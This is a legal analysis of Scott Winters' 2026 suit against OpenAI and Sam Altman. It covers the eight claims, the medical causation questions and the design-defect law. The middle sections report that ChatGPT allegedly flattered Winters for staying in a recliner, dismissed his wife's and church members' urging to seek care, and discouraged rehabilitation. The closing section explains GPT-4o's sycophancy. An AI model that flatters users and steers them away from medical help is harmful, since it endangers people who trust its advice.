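# The legal claims in Scott Winters' 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman

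## The lawsuit, its parties and its eight claims

Scott Winters, a former pastor who lives in Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in the Superior Court of California for the County of San Francisco in July 2026. Winters alleges in Tech Justice Law's *Complaint* that months of wrong medical advice from OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, kept him at home, mostly in a recliner, until a pulmonary embolism (a blockage of arteries in the lungs by blood clots) nearly killed him on July 13, 2025. He makes eight legal claims and seeks both money and court orders that would restrict how OpenAI handles health questions.

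The claims concern GPT-4o, the OpenAI model that Winters began using through ChatGPT in June 2024, the month after its release. Winters also asks the court to halt ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health product, until independent auditors find it safe. OpenAI launched that product in January 2026, after he fell ill.

### The filing

The complaint is dated July 21, 2026, and its case number is blank. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* reports that Winters sued on July 22. *AI in Health Care*, a client note from the law firm ArentFox Schiff, gives July 21 as the filing date and also has no case number. The most likely explanation is that the lawyers signed the complaint on July 21 and the court received it the next day. The difference does not affect any of the eight claims.

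Winters, a Florida resident, can sue in San Francisco because the OpenAI companies have their headquarters there and Altman lives there, according to paragraphs 10 and 11 of Tech Justice Law's complaint. All the claims rest on California law, and Winters has asked for a jury.

### Winters and his lawyers

Winters was 55 when he sued. He has also worked in real estate, holds two master's degrees, and led churches in Georgia, Tennessee and Kentucky before his last post, in North Carolina. Tech Justice Law says in the complaint that he is a pastor, while CBS News and his lawyers, in their publicity, call him a "former pastor". He says he lost his job and his ministry because of the illness. His religion matters to the case because he alleges that ChatGPT's messages drew on it to win his trust.

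Three organisations represent Winters. Tech Justice Law, a litigation and advocacy group in Washington, D.C., helped bring the first suits against Character.AI, a company known for its role-playing chatbots. The Social Media Victims Law Center, which opened in Seattle in 2021, uses product-liability law to push technology companies towards safer design. The Institute for Law, Innovation & Technology is part of Temple University's law school in Philadelphia, and its executive director, Laura Bingham, is one of the lawyers on the complaint. Tech Justice Law's press release announcing the suit, *Pastor Seeks Accountability After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care*, quotes all three organisations. In it, Matthew Bergman, who founded the Seattle centre, argues that a physician who gave such advice would be guilty of malpractice, though none of the suit's eight claims is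 for medical malpractice.

### The defendants

Winters sues three OpenAI companies. Tech Justice Law assigns each a different role:

- OpenAI Foundation, formerly OpenAI, Inc., is the nonprofit parent that governs the rest.
- OpenAI Group PBC, formerly OpenAI OpCo, LLC, is the for-profit business that develops and sells ChatGPT.
- OpenAI Holdings, LLC owns the intellectual property, including GPT-4o.

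The complaint's cover page still lists the first two under their old names. Winters wants all the defendants held "jointly and severally" liable, which would let him collect the full sum from any one of them. Suing every company in the chain also means his lawyers don't have to guess which one a court would hold responsible.

Winters is also suing Altman individually, alleging that Altman sped up GPT-4o's launch in 2024 by bypassing safety protocols. Each of the first five claims includes some version of this accusation, and the seventh consists entirely of it.

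The suit also has twenty unnamed defendants: ten "John Doe" OpenAI employees, who allegedly helped cut the safety tests short, and ten "John Doe" investors, who allegedly pressed for an early release. These placeholders let a plaintiff add real people once he learns who they are, which Tech Justice Law promises to do. The allegations against them are thin so far, with one paragraph for each group and no specific act tied to a specific person. One allegation is that the employees gave suicide prevention too low a priority, but nothing in Winters' story corresponds to it.

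That allegation probably comes from earlier suits against the company. In December 2025, the heirs of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman whose son killed her and then himself, sued in the same court (Fortune, 2025). Like Winters, they sued twenty unnamed employees and investors. They also sued Microsoft, OpenAI's business partner. Winters did not sue Microsoft, although his complaint describes its funding, its computing services and its 27% stake in OpenAI's for-profit arm.

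### What a complaint is

A complaint gives the plaintiff's account of what happened, his legal claims and the relief he wants. Each claim, or cause of action, consists of elements. He must eventually prove every element, normally by showing that it is more likely true than not, but he doesn't have to prove anything when he files the complaint. If OpenAI files a demurrer, a motion arguing that a claim fails even if the facts he alleges are true, the judge will assume they are true when ruling on the motion.

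Winters' complaint contains material that others can check, including images of his chats and quotations from hospital notes. His lawyers chose those extracts, however, and OpenAI can present them alongside the rest of the record. A few allegations have less support, and Tech Justice Law makes them "on information and belief", meaning that the plaintiff believes them but does not know them first-hand. One is the assertion in paragraph 203 that nobody expected Altman to take charge of safety work before the launch.

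Winters has not yet proved any of this in court. OpenAI has said publicly that the chatbot is not meant to replace medical professionals, CBS News reported. ArentFox Schiff writes that the court has since joined the case to a group of other ChatGPT suits. The judge in charge of that group was still appointing lead lawyers in early August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

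### Strict liability and negligence

Winters accuses OpenAI of designing GPT-4o badly and of failing to warn users of the dangers. He brings each accusation under both strict liability and negligence, which accounts for four of the eight claims.

Under strict liability, a seller owes compensation to a buyer injured when a defective ladder rung snaps, even if it inspected every ladder carefully. To prove negligence, the buyer must show that the seller owed him reasonable care, failed to provide it, and injured him as a result. Tech Justice Law therefore bases the first claim, strict liability, on what GPT-4o did and how that compared with what users would expect. It bases the third claim, negligence, on what "a reasonable company" would have done, such as testing the model thoroughly and building in hard stops for conversations about medical care.

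The two theories differ less on warnings. Even under strict liability, the rule in paragraph 131 of the complaint covers only dangers that were "known or knowable" when the maker distributed the product, so what OpenAI could have known matters under both theories.

Under both kinds of claim, Winters must also show that the defect or carelessness was a "substantial factor" in his injury, though it need not have been the only cause.

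Strict liability applies to products, and a court might decide that a chatbot's answers are not a product. Winters' lawyers seem aware of this risk, since they call ChatGPT a "mass-market product and/or product-like software". Negligence doesn't require a product, so the third and fourth claims could survive a ruling that ended the first two.

### The eight claims

The table follows the numbering in the body of the complaint. "All" means the three companies, Altman and the unnamed defendants.

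| No. | Claim | Legal basis | Defendants | Core accusation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Strict liability: defective design | California strict products liability | All | GPT-4o was less safe than users would expect, and its risks outweighed its benefits. |
| 2 | Strict liability: failure to warn | California strict products liability | All | OpenAI gave no adequate warning of dangers that it knew of or could have known of. |
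| 3 | Negligence: defective design | General duty of reasonable care | All | OpenAI carelessly put user engagement ahead of safety and rushed the release. |
| 4 | Negligence: failure to warn | General duty of reasonable care | All | A careful company would have told users plainly not to substitute ChatGPT for a doctor. |
| 5 | Negligence based on licensing statutes | Business and Professions Code §§ 2052 and 4999.9, through Evidence Code § 669 | All | OpenAI practised medicine without a licence through ChatGPT, so the court should presume carelessness. |
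| 6 | Unfair competition | Unfair Competition Law, Business and Professions Code § 17200 | All, though some paragraphs mention only "the OpenAI Defendants" | OpenAI's business practices were unlawful, unfair and likely to deceive users. |
| 7 | Negligent undertaking | Duty of care that comes with taking over another's protective task | Altman only | Altman took charge of safety work before the launch and cut it to a matter of days. |
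| 8 | Invasion of privacy | California Constitution, article I, § 1 | All | GPT-4o's design intruded on Winters' mind and impaired his judgment about treatment. |

The fifth claim relies on negligence per se, a rule under which a court presumes carelessness when someone breaks a safety law and causes the kind of harm the law exists to prevent. The title of Hansen's *Florida Pastor Sues ChatGPT for Practicing Medicine Without a License* wrongly names ChatGPT as the defendant. Winters sued the companies and people behind it, since a chatbot is not a legal person. The title is also imprecise about the claims, because the complaint has no separate claim for unlicensed practice. The complaint uses that accusation to support the presumption of carelessness in the fifth claim and as the "unlawful" business practice in the sixth. A ruling that software cannot practise medicine would weaken both claims,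 but the first four do not depend on that question.

The sixth claim is brought under the Unfair Competition Law, which lets private plaintiffs seek restitution (the return of money) and injunctions (court orders to do something or stop doing it). The other seven claims seek damages for the injury.

The complaint contains drafting errors, some of which could confuse readers. In the closing list of relief, Tech Justice Law calls the unfair-competition claim the "fifth", though it is the sixth in the body, and includes no headings for the actual fifth, seventh and eighth claims. Paragraph 10 mentions a "fatal injury within this State", but Winters survived and lives in Florida.

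In a more consequential mistake, Winters' lawyers invoke sections 377.30 and following of California's Code of Civil Procedure for each of the first five claims and ask for "survival damages" as if for an heir. Those sections deal with claims that survive a person's death. Winters is alive and does not need them to sue over his own injuries. Amending the complaint could probably fix the problem, but until then OpenAI's lawyers can easily object.

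### The "first of its kind" label

Much of the attention to the case came from its billing as a first. The Next Web called it the "first case of its kind" in the headline of *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice*. The article itself credited a more careful claim to Futurism, a technology news site, which knew of no earlier suit that tried to hold a general-purpose chatbot responsible for wrong medical advice. The qualifier "general-purpose" matters because Pennsylvania had sued Character.AI in May 2026 over character-playing chatbots that allegedly posed as licensed medical professionals, as ArentFox Schiff notes.

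Winters was not the first to accuse OpenAI of practising medicine without authorisation or to seek a pause to ChatGPT Health. A suit filed in the same San Francisco court ten weeks earlier did both. The family of Samuel Nelson, a college student who died of an overdose, sued OpenAI and Altman on May 12, 2026. They alleged that he had followed ChatGPT's medical advice about mixing substances, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026). Futurism's Harrison Dupré also described the case as one about medical advice in *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT Medical Advice That Allegedly Killed College Student*, published the day the family filed it. Winters' lawyers almost certainly knew about the earlier suit, since Tech Justice Law lists it among its own cases.

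ArentFox Schiff instead describes the case as the first test of whether product liability and negligence per se can apply to a chatbot's design. That is too broad for product liability, because the San Francisco court had already coordinated twelve product-liability cases over ChatGPT in February 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

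Winters' case differs from the Nelson family's in the kind of question asked. Nelson's family sued over advice on recreational drugs, whereas Winters was sick and asked about his symptoms, test results and treatment, which people ordinarily ask a doctor about. According to Tech Justice Law, OpenAI has acknowledged that more than 230 million people a week turn to ChatGPT for medical advice.

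## What Winters says happened and how he was harmed

Seven of the eight claims depend on Winters' allegation that ChatGPT gave him medical advice, that he followed it, and that this caused his embolism. Tech Justice Law sets out his account, which is still unproven, in the introduction to the complaint and in paragraphs 17 to 75.

### From general questions to treatment plans

Winters' health problems began in 2022, two years before he first used ChatGPT. He saw several doctors, felt that they largely dismissed his symptoms, and spent many hours researching them online. In 2024 he was diagnosed with small intestinal bacterial overgrowth (SIBO), an excess of bacteria in the small bowel, and chronic prostatitis, a persistent inflammation of the prostate.

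When Winters started using GPT-4o in June 2024, he asked mostly about geography, politics and the Bible. He sometimes asked, in general terms, how his two conditions were connected. His questions became more personal that autumn. On October 16 he asked why the top of his thigh tended to go numb. ChatGPT listed possible reasons, explained when to seek medical attention and advised him to consult a healthcare provider. That is roughly the kind of answer he says he should have received in June 2025.

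In February 2025 he asked ChatGPT whether his prostate blood test results were typical of his kind of prostatitis. ChatGPT replied that they were not, asked whether the results were his own, and offered to help with a treatment plan. It then drafted a three-step programme of diet, supplements and relaxation. On March 4 it gave him a schedule of morning, midday and evening doses of allicin and berberine, two supplements used against SIBO. Winters alleges that reminders to see a professional became rarer as the conversations grew longer. This allegation matters mainly to the failure-to-warn claims.

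Winters doesn't allege that the supplements or the diet caused his clots, but these months help explain why he came to trust a chatbot when he felt ignored by doctors.

### Dizziness and a collapse in church

On the evening of June 4, 2025, Winters suddenly became dizzy at home. He typed in his blood pressure readings, and ChatGPT compared the sitting and standing figures, ruled out some conditions and called others more likely. He feared he had Parkinson's disease or multiple system atrophy, a rare degenerative disease that affects movement and blood pressure. ChatGPT mentioned a neurologist in passing, then gave its own analysis and concluded his vital signs were normal.

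Four days later he had a worse spell while preaching and had to abandon the service. Church staff called emergency medical personnel, who examined him and said his condition appeared stable. At home he described the episode to ChatGPT, which told him to "take it easy" and assured him his symptoms would improve. He took leave from the church to recover.

Winters then asked which medicines might help with dizziness. ChatGPT replied that he had dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control heart rate and blood pressure. It listed drugs that could help "with a skilled provider", but added that he would probably recover without medication. It told him he was already doing "90% of what a dysautonomia-aware clinic would recommend". Tech Justice Law interprets this as a hint that he didn't need a doctor.

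On June 10 he was too dizzy to walk and crawled to the bathroom. The room began spinning again, and he ended up back on the floor. He photographed the distance to his recliner and asked ChatGPT how to reach it safely. ChatGPT gave him instructions for scooting across the floor, then told him to recline, drink, breathe and avoid food for about an hour. According to paragraph 47, it did not direct him to seek immediate medical attention. This may be the most damaging exchange for OpenAI, because a man who cannot stand two days after collapsing in public needs an urgent examination, whatever the cause.

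### Five weeks in a recliner

Winters spent most of the next five weeks in the recliner. ChatGPT assured him that reclining was right, called his dizzy spells "crashes" and described them as part of his nervous system's recovery. It often put this in religious terms. In one message, it promised that when he stood again, it would be because he had been "faithful in the recliner".

ChatGPT also told him when to take hydroxyzine, a sedating antihistamine, and approved his taking two antidepressants, nortriptyline and Lexapro, together. All three require a prescription in the United States. Tech Justice Law does not identify a prescriber or make clear which of the drugs he took. If a clinician was prescribing for him that June, OpenAI will want to know what that clinician was told and what they advised. All three drugs can cause dizziness, so they are another possible explanation for some of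 his later symptoms.

In June, Winters told ChatGPT that people in his church thought he was crazy for not going to the hospital. ChatGPT called his decision "incredibly brave" and described it as "a calm, deliberate, and physiologically sound path to recovery". It added that most people, including well-meaning church members, didn't understand. When he admitted that he couldn't explain his illness to his wife, it replied that even doctors misunderstood what he was going through.

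In an interview carried by KYMA's *Florida man sues OpenAI after ChatGPT's guidance lands him in the hospital* (2026), Winters recalled ChatGPT telling him that emergency room staff would do blood work, an EKG (a recording of the heart's electrical activity) and other routine checks, then send him home. He thought it had told him this more than once.

About two weeks before the embolism, ChatGPT suggested that his condition would count as serious only after another eight to ten episodes. It told him that his "careful recliner-based micro-recovery is exactly what's buying your future".

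### The embolism and the advice against rehabilitation

Hours before the emergency, Winters reported odd twinges and a tender groin and asked whether he should go to the hospital. ChatGPT replied that the tenderness was "very likely another minor piece of the long story" of his gut and pelvic trouble, and "not something dangerous". Tech Justice Law calls this pain the onset of the embolism. More precisely, it could have come from a clot in a deep vein of the leg or pelvis, since most pulmonary embolisms start as deep-vein clots that travel to the lungs. Groin tenderness after five weeks of sitting was a reason to examine him quickly.

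On the morning of July 13, Winters had severe chest pain, palpitations, vomiting and shortness of breath, and he called 911. He was convulsing and drifting in and out of consciousness when he reached the hospital. Scans there showed massive clots in both lungs.

The next day, according to paragraph 73, ChatGPT encouraged him to avoid the rehabilitation programme his doctors had recommended and helped him plan a recovery at home. The same paragraph places this conversation "only days after" the embolism, so the date may be wrong. Winters wrote that his wife, a registered nurse, was going to make him go. ChatGPT described her advice as "pressure" and warned that her opinion "may not be safe for your unique situation".

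The embolism happened before this conversation, so the conversation cannot have caused it. The conversation could matter to damages if it slowed his recovery, but Winters does not allege that he skipped rehabilitation, and paragraph 65 quotes notes from his occupational therapists. It is mainly useful as evidence of how GPT-4o behaved, because the model allegedly kept recommending its own plan over the advice of his doctors and his wife, even after a near-fatal emergency.

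### The injuries

Winters alleges these harms:

- A massive pulmonary embolism, with strain on the right ventricle, the chamber of the heart that pumps blood to the lungs.
- A stay in intensive care, followed by a need for occupational therapy and inpatient rehabilitation.
- Several weeks of dependence on his family, mainly his wife and daughter, for help with standing, walking, eating, dressing and using the bathroom.
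- Psychological harm. His doctors recommended a psychiatric consultation, and he says he faces years of physical and psychological recovery.
- The loss of his career, his ministry and his home.

Hospital records should make the physical injuries easy to prove, but the financial losses are less clear. In the Social Media Victims Law Center's press release, *Pastor Sues After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care*, Winters says he lost "my job, my career, my ministry, my home, everything". The complaint doesn't state when he lost the job or how he lost the home. He had already gone on leave in June because of the dizziness. To recover lost earnings, he will need to show that better advice would have let him return to work or at least shortened his absence.

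### Two medical explanations

Winters alleges in paragraph 63 that hospital doctors concluded his embolism had developed because he moved too little, and that they thought smaller, earlier embolisms had possibly caused the symptoms he had taken for dysautonomia.

If immobility caused the clots, ChatGPT's advice helped create the danger. Winters would have to prove that weeks in the recliner caused the clots, and that he would have moved more if ChatGPT had answered differently. If he already had small clots in early June, the advice instead delayed their treatment. He would then have to prove that a doctor would have found those clots and that treatment would have prevented the July 13 emergency.

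The two explanations can be combined. In that version, small clots made Winters dizzy, and the dizziness and ChatGPT's reassurance kept him in the recliner. Sitting still led to more and larger clots. A doctor could have interrupted this at several points by finding the clots and prescribing anticoagulants, drugs that keep clots from growing and new ones from forming. This version is probably his strongest case, because he would not need to show that ChatGPT caused the first clot.

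The dates complicate Winters' claim, however. He was not confined to a recliner on June 4, and on June 8 he was well enough to start preaching a sermon. If clots caused those first dizzy spells, something other than the recliner caused the clots, and OpenAI could argue that the same unknown cause would have produced the July embolism anyway. If clots did not cause the spells, a scan in early June might have found nothing in his lungs. A doctor might still have told him to keep moving, but that advice would have helped him only if immobility later caused the clots.

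Winters' public account emphasises the delay in treatment. In the press release from Social Media Victims Law Center, he says he had serious symptoms of an embolism for six weeks while ChatGPT attributed them to something else. CBS News opened its report with the allegation that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment for earlier symptoms. The dizziness began about six weeks before July 13, so he is treating the first spells as signs of an embolism. His doctors said only that they "possibly" were. The complaint's introduction places more emphasis on immobility, which it says the doctors considered the likely cause.

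The choice also affects how much harm Winters can attribute to OpenAI. If the advice created the danger, he can seek compensation for the whole embolism. If it only delayed treatment, he can seek compensation only for the extra damage the delay caused, because he would have needed some treatment for clots anyway.

The hospital notes are better evidence that ChatGPT was wrong than that it caused the embolism. One doctor wrote, "I do not believe he has any dysautonomia (self-diagnosed from the internet)." Another note called the condition "less likely", which is more cautious than KYMA's report that a doctor rejected the diagnosis as "flat out wrong". The occupational therapists referred to unreliable, inaccurate or incomplete information from ChatGPT, but they were recording what Winters relied on, not giving an opinion about what caused his clots. A mistaken diagnosis also does not by itself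 show that a correct one would have changed the outcome.

### Medical evidence on immobility and treatment

Immobility raises the risk of clots because blood flows more slowly through the leg veins when the calf muscles aren't pumping it back towards the heart. But the size of this effect supports Winters' claim less than his doctors' conclusion might suggest. The European Society of Cardiology's 2019 guidelines on acute pulmonary embolism classify both bed rest of more than three days and prolonged sitting, such as on a long flight, as weak risk factors, meaning that each less than doubles the odds of a clot. A hip or knee replacement raises the odds more than tenfold.

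The twofold figure matters because the standard of proof is "more likely true than not". If a risk factor multiplies the risk of a disease by *R*, then among people with the factor, it causes roughly (*R* − 1)/*R* of the cases. That share exceeds one half only when *R* is greater than 2. If *R* is 1.8, the share is about 44%, so on population figures alone, immobility would be slightly less likely than not to be the cause.

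Winters can use evidence about his own case as well as population figures. Five weeks in a recliner may carry a higher risk than three days in bed. An expert can also examine his records, rule out other causes such as cancer, recent surgery or an inherited clotting disorder, and conclude that immobility was the most likely remaining cause. The hospital doctors may have reasoned this way, though the complaint doesn't explain how they reached their view.

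The evidence that treatment works is much stronger. In a British trial published in 1960, *Anticoagulant Drugs in the Treatment of Pulmonary Embolism*, Barritt and Jordan randomly assigned patients with an embolism to receive anticoagulants or not. Of the 19 untreated patients, five died of pulmonary embolism and five more survived further embolisms. None of the 16 treated patients had either outcome. The trial was tiny, and the doctors diagnosed embolisms without modern scans, but no one could ethically repeat it now. Carson and colleagues followed 399 patients, nearly all of them treated, in *The Clinical Course of Pulmonary Embolism* (1992). Only 10 (2.5%) died of pulmonary embolism within a year.

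Since Winters survived, the repeat embolisms matter more to his case than the deaths. More than half of Barritt and Jordan's untreated patients had another embolism, fatal or not, and none of the treated patients did. If Winters had clots in early June and a doctor had found them, treatment would very probably have prevented the July emergency. The weak point in the delay explanation is proving that he had clots then.

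### California's "substantial factor" test

California's standard jury instruction on causation, CACI No. 430, defines a substantial factor as one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It must be more than remote or trivial. In most cases, the judge can add that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it.

The first part of this test helps Winters. Several causes can each be substantial, so OpenAI can't escape liability just by pointing out that the dizziness also kept him in the recliner. A jury could easily decide that weeks of messages praising his recovery in the recliner were more than a trivial cause.

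The "same harm" part is harder for Winters. Tech Justice Law states in paragraph 41 that he was mainly confined to the recliner by frequent dizzy spells and felt faint when he moved around the house, so he might have stayed there without ChatGPT's encouragement. ChatGPT also urged him to move in some messages. According to paragraph 53, it wrote about rebuilding his "upright capacity" and offered to plan a first attempt at standing. According to paragraph 56, he completed stretches and breathing exercises it had prescribed. OpenAI could use these passages to argue that the chatbot was trying to get him out of the chair gradually.

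California courts also require more than a lost chance of a better result. In *Dumas v. Cooney* (1991), a case about a late diagnosis of lung cancer, a state appeals court denied compensation for a reduced chance of survival when the patient would probably have died anyway. If a June visit to a doctor had a 30% chance of preventing the embolism, Winters would recover nothing on the delay explanation, rather than 30% of his damages. If the chance was above 50%, he could recover in full for the harm that the visit would have prevented, before any reduction for his own fault.

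### Whether better advice would have changed anything

Winters must also persuade a jury that he would have acted on better advice. OpenAI can argue that he wouldn't have, because he had lost faith in doctors before he ever used ChatGPT. Members of his church urged him to go to the hospital, and so did members of his family, according to the complaint's introduction. His wife had professional training and presumably saw him every day, although the complaint doesn't describe what she told him in June. OpenAI can also argue that if he ignored all these people, he would have ignored a chatbot that agreed with them.

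Winters says he ignored them because, when he brought their concerns to ChatGPT, it gave him reasons to dismiss them. The message about his church members supports this, since it responds directly to their advice. His argument would be stronger with evidence that he was ready to go to the hospital until ChatGPT talked him out of it. In paragraph 101, he alleges something close to that, saying that between January and July 2025 he repeatedly questioned whether ChatGPT was certain he didn't need professional help. The dates and wording of those questions could matter more to causation than any of the religious messages.

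The June 8 examination also complicates his case because ChatGPT was not his only source of reassurance. An ambulance crew saw Winters right after his collapse and told him he appeared stable. However, an ambulance crew cannot rule out a pulmonary embolism, because the diagnosis usually requires a CT scan in a hospital. The crew's finding also could not account for what happened later, including his inability to stand on June 10 and the pain in his groin in July.

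A hospital might also have missed the clots in June, when Winters' main complaint was dizziness. Dizziness has many causes, and a doctor might not have ordered a lung scan, so ChatGPT's alleged prediction that an emergency room would run routine tests and send him home could have been accurate. By July 13, his groin tenderness would have made a clot much easier to suspect, but the large embolism was only hours away. If he had gone to a hospital then, he could still have been under medical care, and perhaps already on anticoagulants, when it struck.

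Other users' experiences suggest that a different reply can lead people to see a doctor. When Bethany Crystal, a business consultant in New York, asked ChatGPT about red spots on her legs, it told her that she needed immediate evaluation for a possible bleeding risk. She turned out to have a rare autoimmune disorder, and she told Michigan Public (2026) that she might not have reached the emergency room in time if ChatGPT had been less insistent.

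OpenAI promotes a case even closer to Winters'. Over Memorial Day weekend in 2025, less than two weeks before Winters' first dizzy spell, a Michigan man named Aten described months of symptoms to ChatGPT. It said he might have a pulmonary embolism and told him to see a doctor right away. Tests eventually showed congestive heart failure. Aten's wife, also a nurse, had already urged him to take the symptoms seriously.

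Neither of these two success stories, one of which the defendant chose, shows what Winters would have done. Aten was short of breath and had coughed up reddish sputum, which pointed more clearly to the lungs than the dizziness Winters reported. Still, OpenAI will find it awkward to advertise that ChatGPT's advice leads people to see a doctor while arguing in court that its advice made no difference to Winters.

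## Defective design

Winters alleges in his first and third claims that OpenAI designed GPT-4o badly. Only the first, for strict liability, requires GPT-4o to be a product. OpenAI's lawyers will probably dispute that it is one before they argue about any particular feature, and winning that point would end the first claim without a trial.

### Whether ChatGPT is a product

Tech Justice Law asserts in paragraph 114 of the complaint that ChatGPT is a product, but does not argue the point. The label brings in a body of law that some people call "highly punitive", according to slides on chatbot liability from George Mason University (2026). A footnote adds the helpful fact that Winters bought a ChatGPT Plus subscription in June 2025, the month his dizzy spells began, so OpenAI was charging him for at least part of the period in dispute.

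OpenAI's best precedent is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, an older case with a name confusingly close to Winters' own. In 1988, two people used *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms were safe, ate what they had picked, and became so ill that they needed liver transplants. Sneed (1991), writing for the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court that was applying California law, ruled for the publisher. He reasoned that a book's paper and print may be a product but its ideas and expression are not, and that the mushroom hunters were complaining about the ideas.

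Sneed feared that liability without fault would deter people from sharing what they know. The plaintiffs suggested limiting this liability to books that teach dangerous physical activities, but he thought no court could draw that line clearly. In the medical cases he cited, a nursing student who tried a constipation remedy from a textbook lost in court, and a suit over a death from a published diet also failed. Winters' first claim fails if ChatGPT's treatment plans resemble the diet book.

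Winters can still argue that ChatGPT is a product under Sneed's opinion. Several courts had treated aeronautical charts as products, and Sneed distinguished them from the guide because a chart is a technical tool, much like a compass. He added that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might also be a product. Winters typed in blood pressure readings and ChatGPT returned an assessment of them, so he can argue that it worked more like a faulty compass than a book about compasses. Putnam also hadn't written or edited the guide, whereas OpenAI built the system that composed every answer. A San Francisco judge doesn't have to follow a federal court's reading of California law.

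Plaintiffs in chatbot cases rely instead on *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued in Florida over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had been talking to role-playing chatbots on Character.AI. In May 2025, federal judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of her claims. Conway treated the Character.AI app as a product only where the claims arose from defects in the app, not from ideas or expressions within it. The alleged defects she listed included the failure to check users' ages and the human mannerisms that the company had programmed into its characters. She reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged defects.

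That last step would help Winters, because it lets a plaintiff challenge a product's design even when the injury came through words. But Conway was applying Florida law, and she assumed that Garcia's allegations were true. She also left open whether the chatbot's output counts as speech, although ArentFox Schiff says she rejected the free-speech defence. Character.AI and Google, both defendants in Garcia's case, reportedly settled with five families in January 2026. Goldman warns in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like this may give plaintiffs "false hope" about how their cases will end.

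*Hardin v. PDX, Inc.* (2014), a California Court of Appeal decision, comes closer to Winters' facts. Kathleen Hardin went blind and suffered severe scarring after taking lamotrigine, a prescription drug that can cause a life-threatening skin reaction. The leaflet from her pharmacy left out the warning about that reaction. She sued PDX, whose software let the pharmacy print a shortened leaflet. PDX argued that information is not a product. The court answered that Hardin was blaming the software, not the information it produced, and would not rule that theory out. It was deciding only whether her claim had "minimal merit", so it did not hold that the software was a product. Hardin could also point to a specific programming change that removed the warning. Winters has to find something comparable in a system whose faults appear mainly in the wording of its responses.

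California judges disagreed about the same question in earlier social media cases. In 2023, one state trial judge called Facebook more like a service than a product. Another, Carolyn Kuhl, dismissed product-liability claims against several platforms that year but let a negligence claim continue. A federal judge in Oakland instead considered the platforms' features individually and allowed product claims over some of them. In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause a federal ChatGPT suit over a man who killed his mother and himself, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). That dispute was about overlap with cases in state court, so the decision doesn't settle the product question.

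If the San Francisco court takes the feature-by-feature approach, part of Winters' first claim will probably survive a demurrer. Default memory settings and the lack of an emergency cut-off look like matters of how the software functions. Sycophancy is harder to separate from expression, because a jury can see it only by reading what ChatGPT wrote.

### California's two tests for a design defect

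The California Supreme Court held in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978) that a plaintiff can prove defective design under either of two tests. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. Under the risk-benefit test, a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits. Tech Justice Law invokes both tests in paragraph 116 of the complaint.

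The consumer-expectations test favors a plaintiff who can argue that the product's failure was obvious. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the California Supreme Court limited the test to products whose users know from everyday experience how safe the product should be. OpenAI can argue that ordinary people don't have settled expectations about how a language model should interpret symptoms. Winters can reply that nobody needs expertise to see what went wrong on June 10, when ChatGPT allegedly coached him back to his recliner instead of telling him to get help.

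However, his lawyers pleaded a different expectation in paragraph 117, where they write that a reasonable consumer would not expect a chatbot to encourage "delusional and conspiratorial convictions during a mental health crisis". Winters doesn't allege that he had delusions or believed in a conspiracy. The wording fits the other ChatGPT suits in San Francisco better, since those plaintiffs accuse the chatbot of reinforcing delusional beliefs, according to the National Law Review. Tech Justice Law probably carried it over from one of them.

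The mistake is easy to fix because Winters already alleges in paragraph 135, under the failure-to-warn claim, that consumers would not expect ChatGPT to give incorrect medical advice or discourage people from seeking in-person care when they badly need it. But the first claim incorporates only the paragraphs before it, so it lacks the one expectation that matches the injury. A judge who noticed this would almost certainly let Winters amend the complaint.

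For the risk-benefit test, *Barker* lists five considerations:

- how serious the danger is
- how likely it is to cause harm
- whether a safer design was feasible at the time
- what that design would have cost
- what disadvantages it would have had for the product and its users.

*Barker* also shifts the burden of proof. Once Winters shows that the design caused his injury, OpenAI must prove that the benefits outweighed the risks. This matters because OpenAI holds the usage records and internal tests that would show how often GPT-4o gave dangerous advice and how often a stricter version would have refused harmless questions.

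### The features Winters blames

**Memory.** A language model does not by itself retain earlier conversations. OpenAI's memory feature, which Tech Justice Law dates to September 2024, saved details about a user and supplied them to the model in later chats. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, called "dreaming", that drew on past conversations without the user asking it to save anything. Memory was on by default, and Winters left it on.

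ChatGPT's stored profile described Winters as "faith-centered" and "analytical", and noted that he was dealing with complex health problems and used scripture and prayer to keep up hope. Winters alleges that ChatGPT then answered medical questions in the language of his earlier Bible study, which made its advice feel personal and authentic. But memory is also useful in medicine, since a doctor who knows a patient's history usually gives better advice. His better argument, in paragraph 85, is that OpenAI had the details of a worsening illness and used them to personalise its answers but not to trigger a safety response.

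**Human-like manner.** GPT-4o wrote in the first person and expressed sympathy. OpenAI shapes that manner through training and through instructions about tone, so it can reasonably be called a design choice. ChatGPT repeatedly told Winters "I am here with you", and he alleges that this blurred the line between generated text and real concern. The only study that Tech Justice Law cites within the first claim, by Zainab Iftikhar and colleagues, concerns chatbots acting as mental-health counsellors, so it offers limited support for a claim about a missed blood clot. The warm tone may have made wrong medical advice more persuasive to a man who felt that his doctors had dismissed him, though it didn't make the advice wrong.

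**Sycophancy** is a model's tendency to agree with and flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people often prefer answers that agree with them. In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o much more sycophantic, and began withdrawing it within days. The company later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signals that had limited flattery. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because its other tests looked good.

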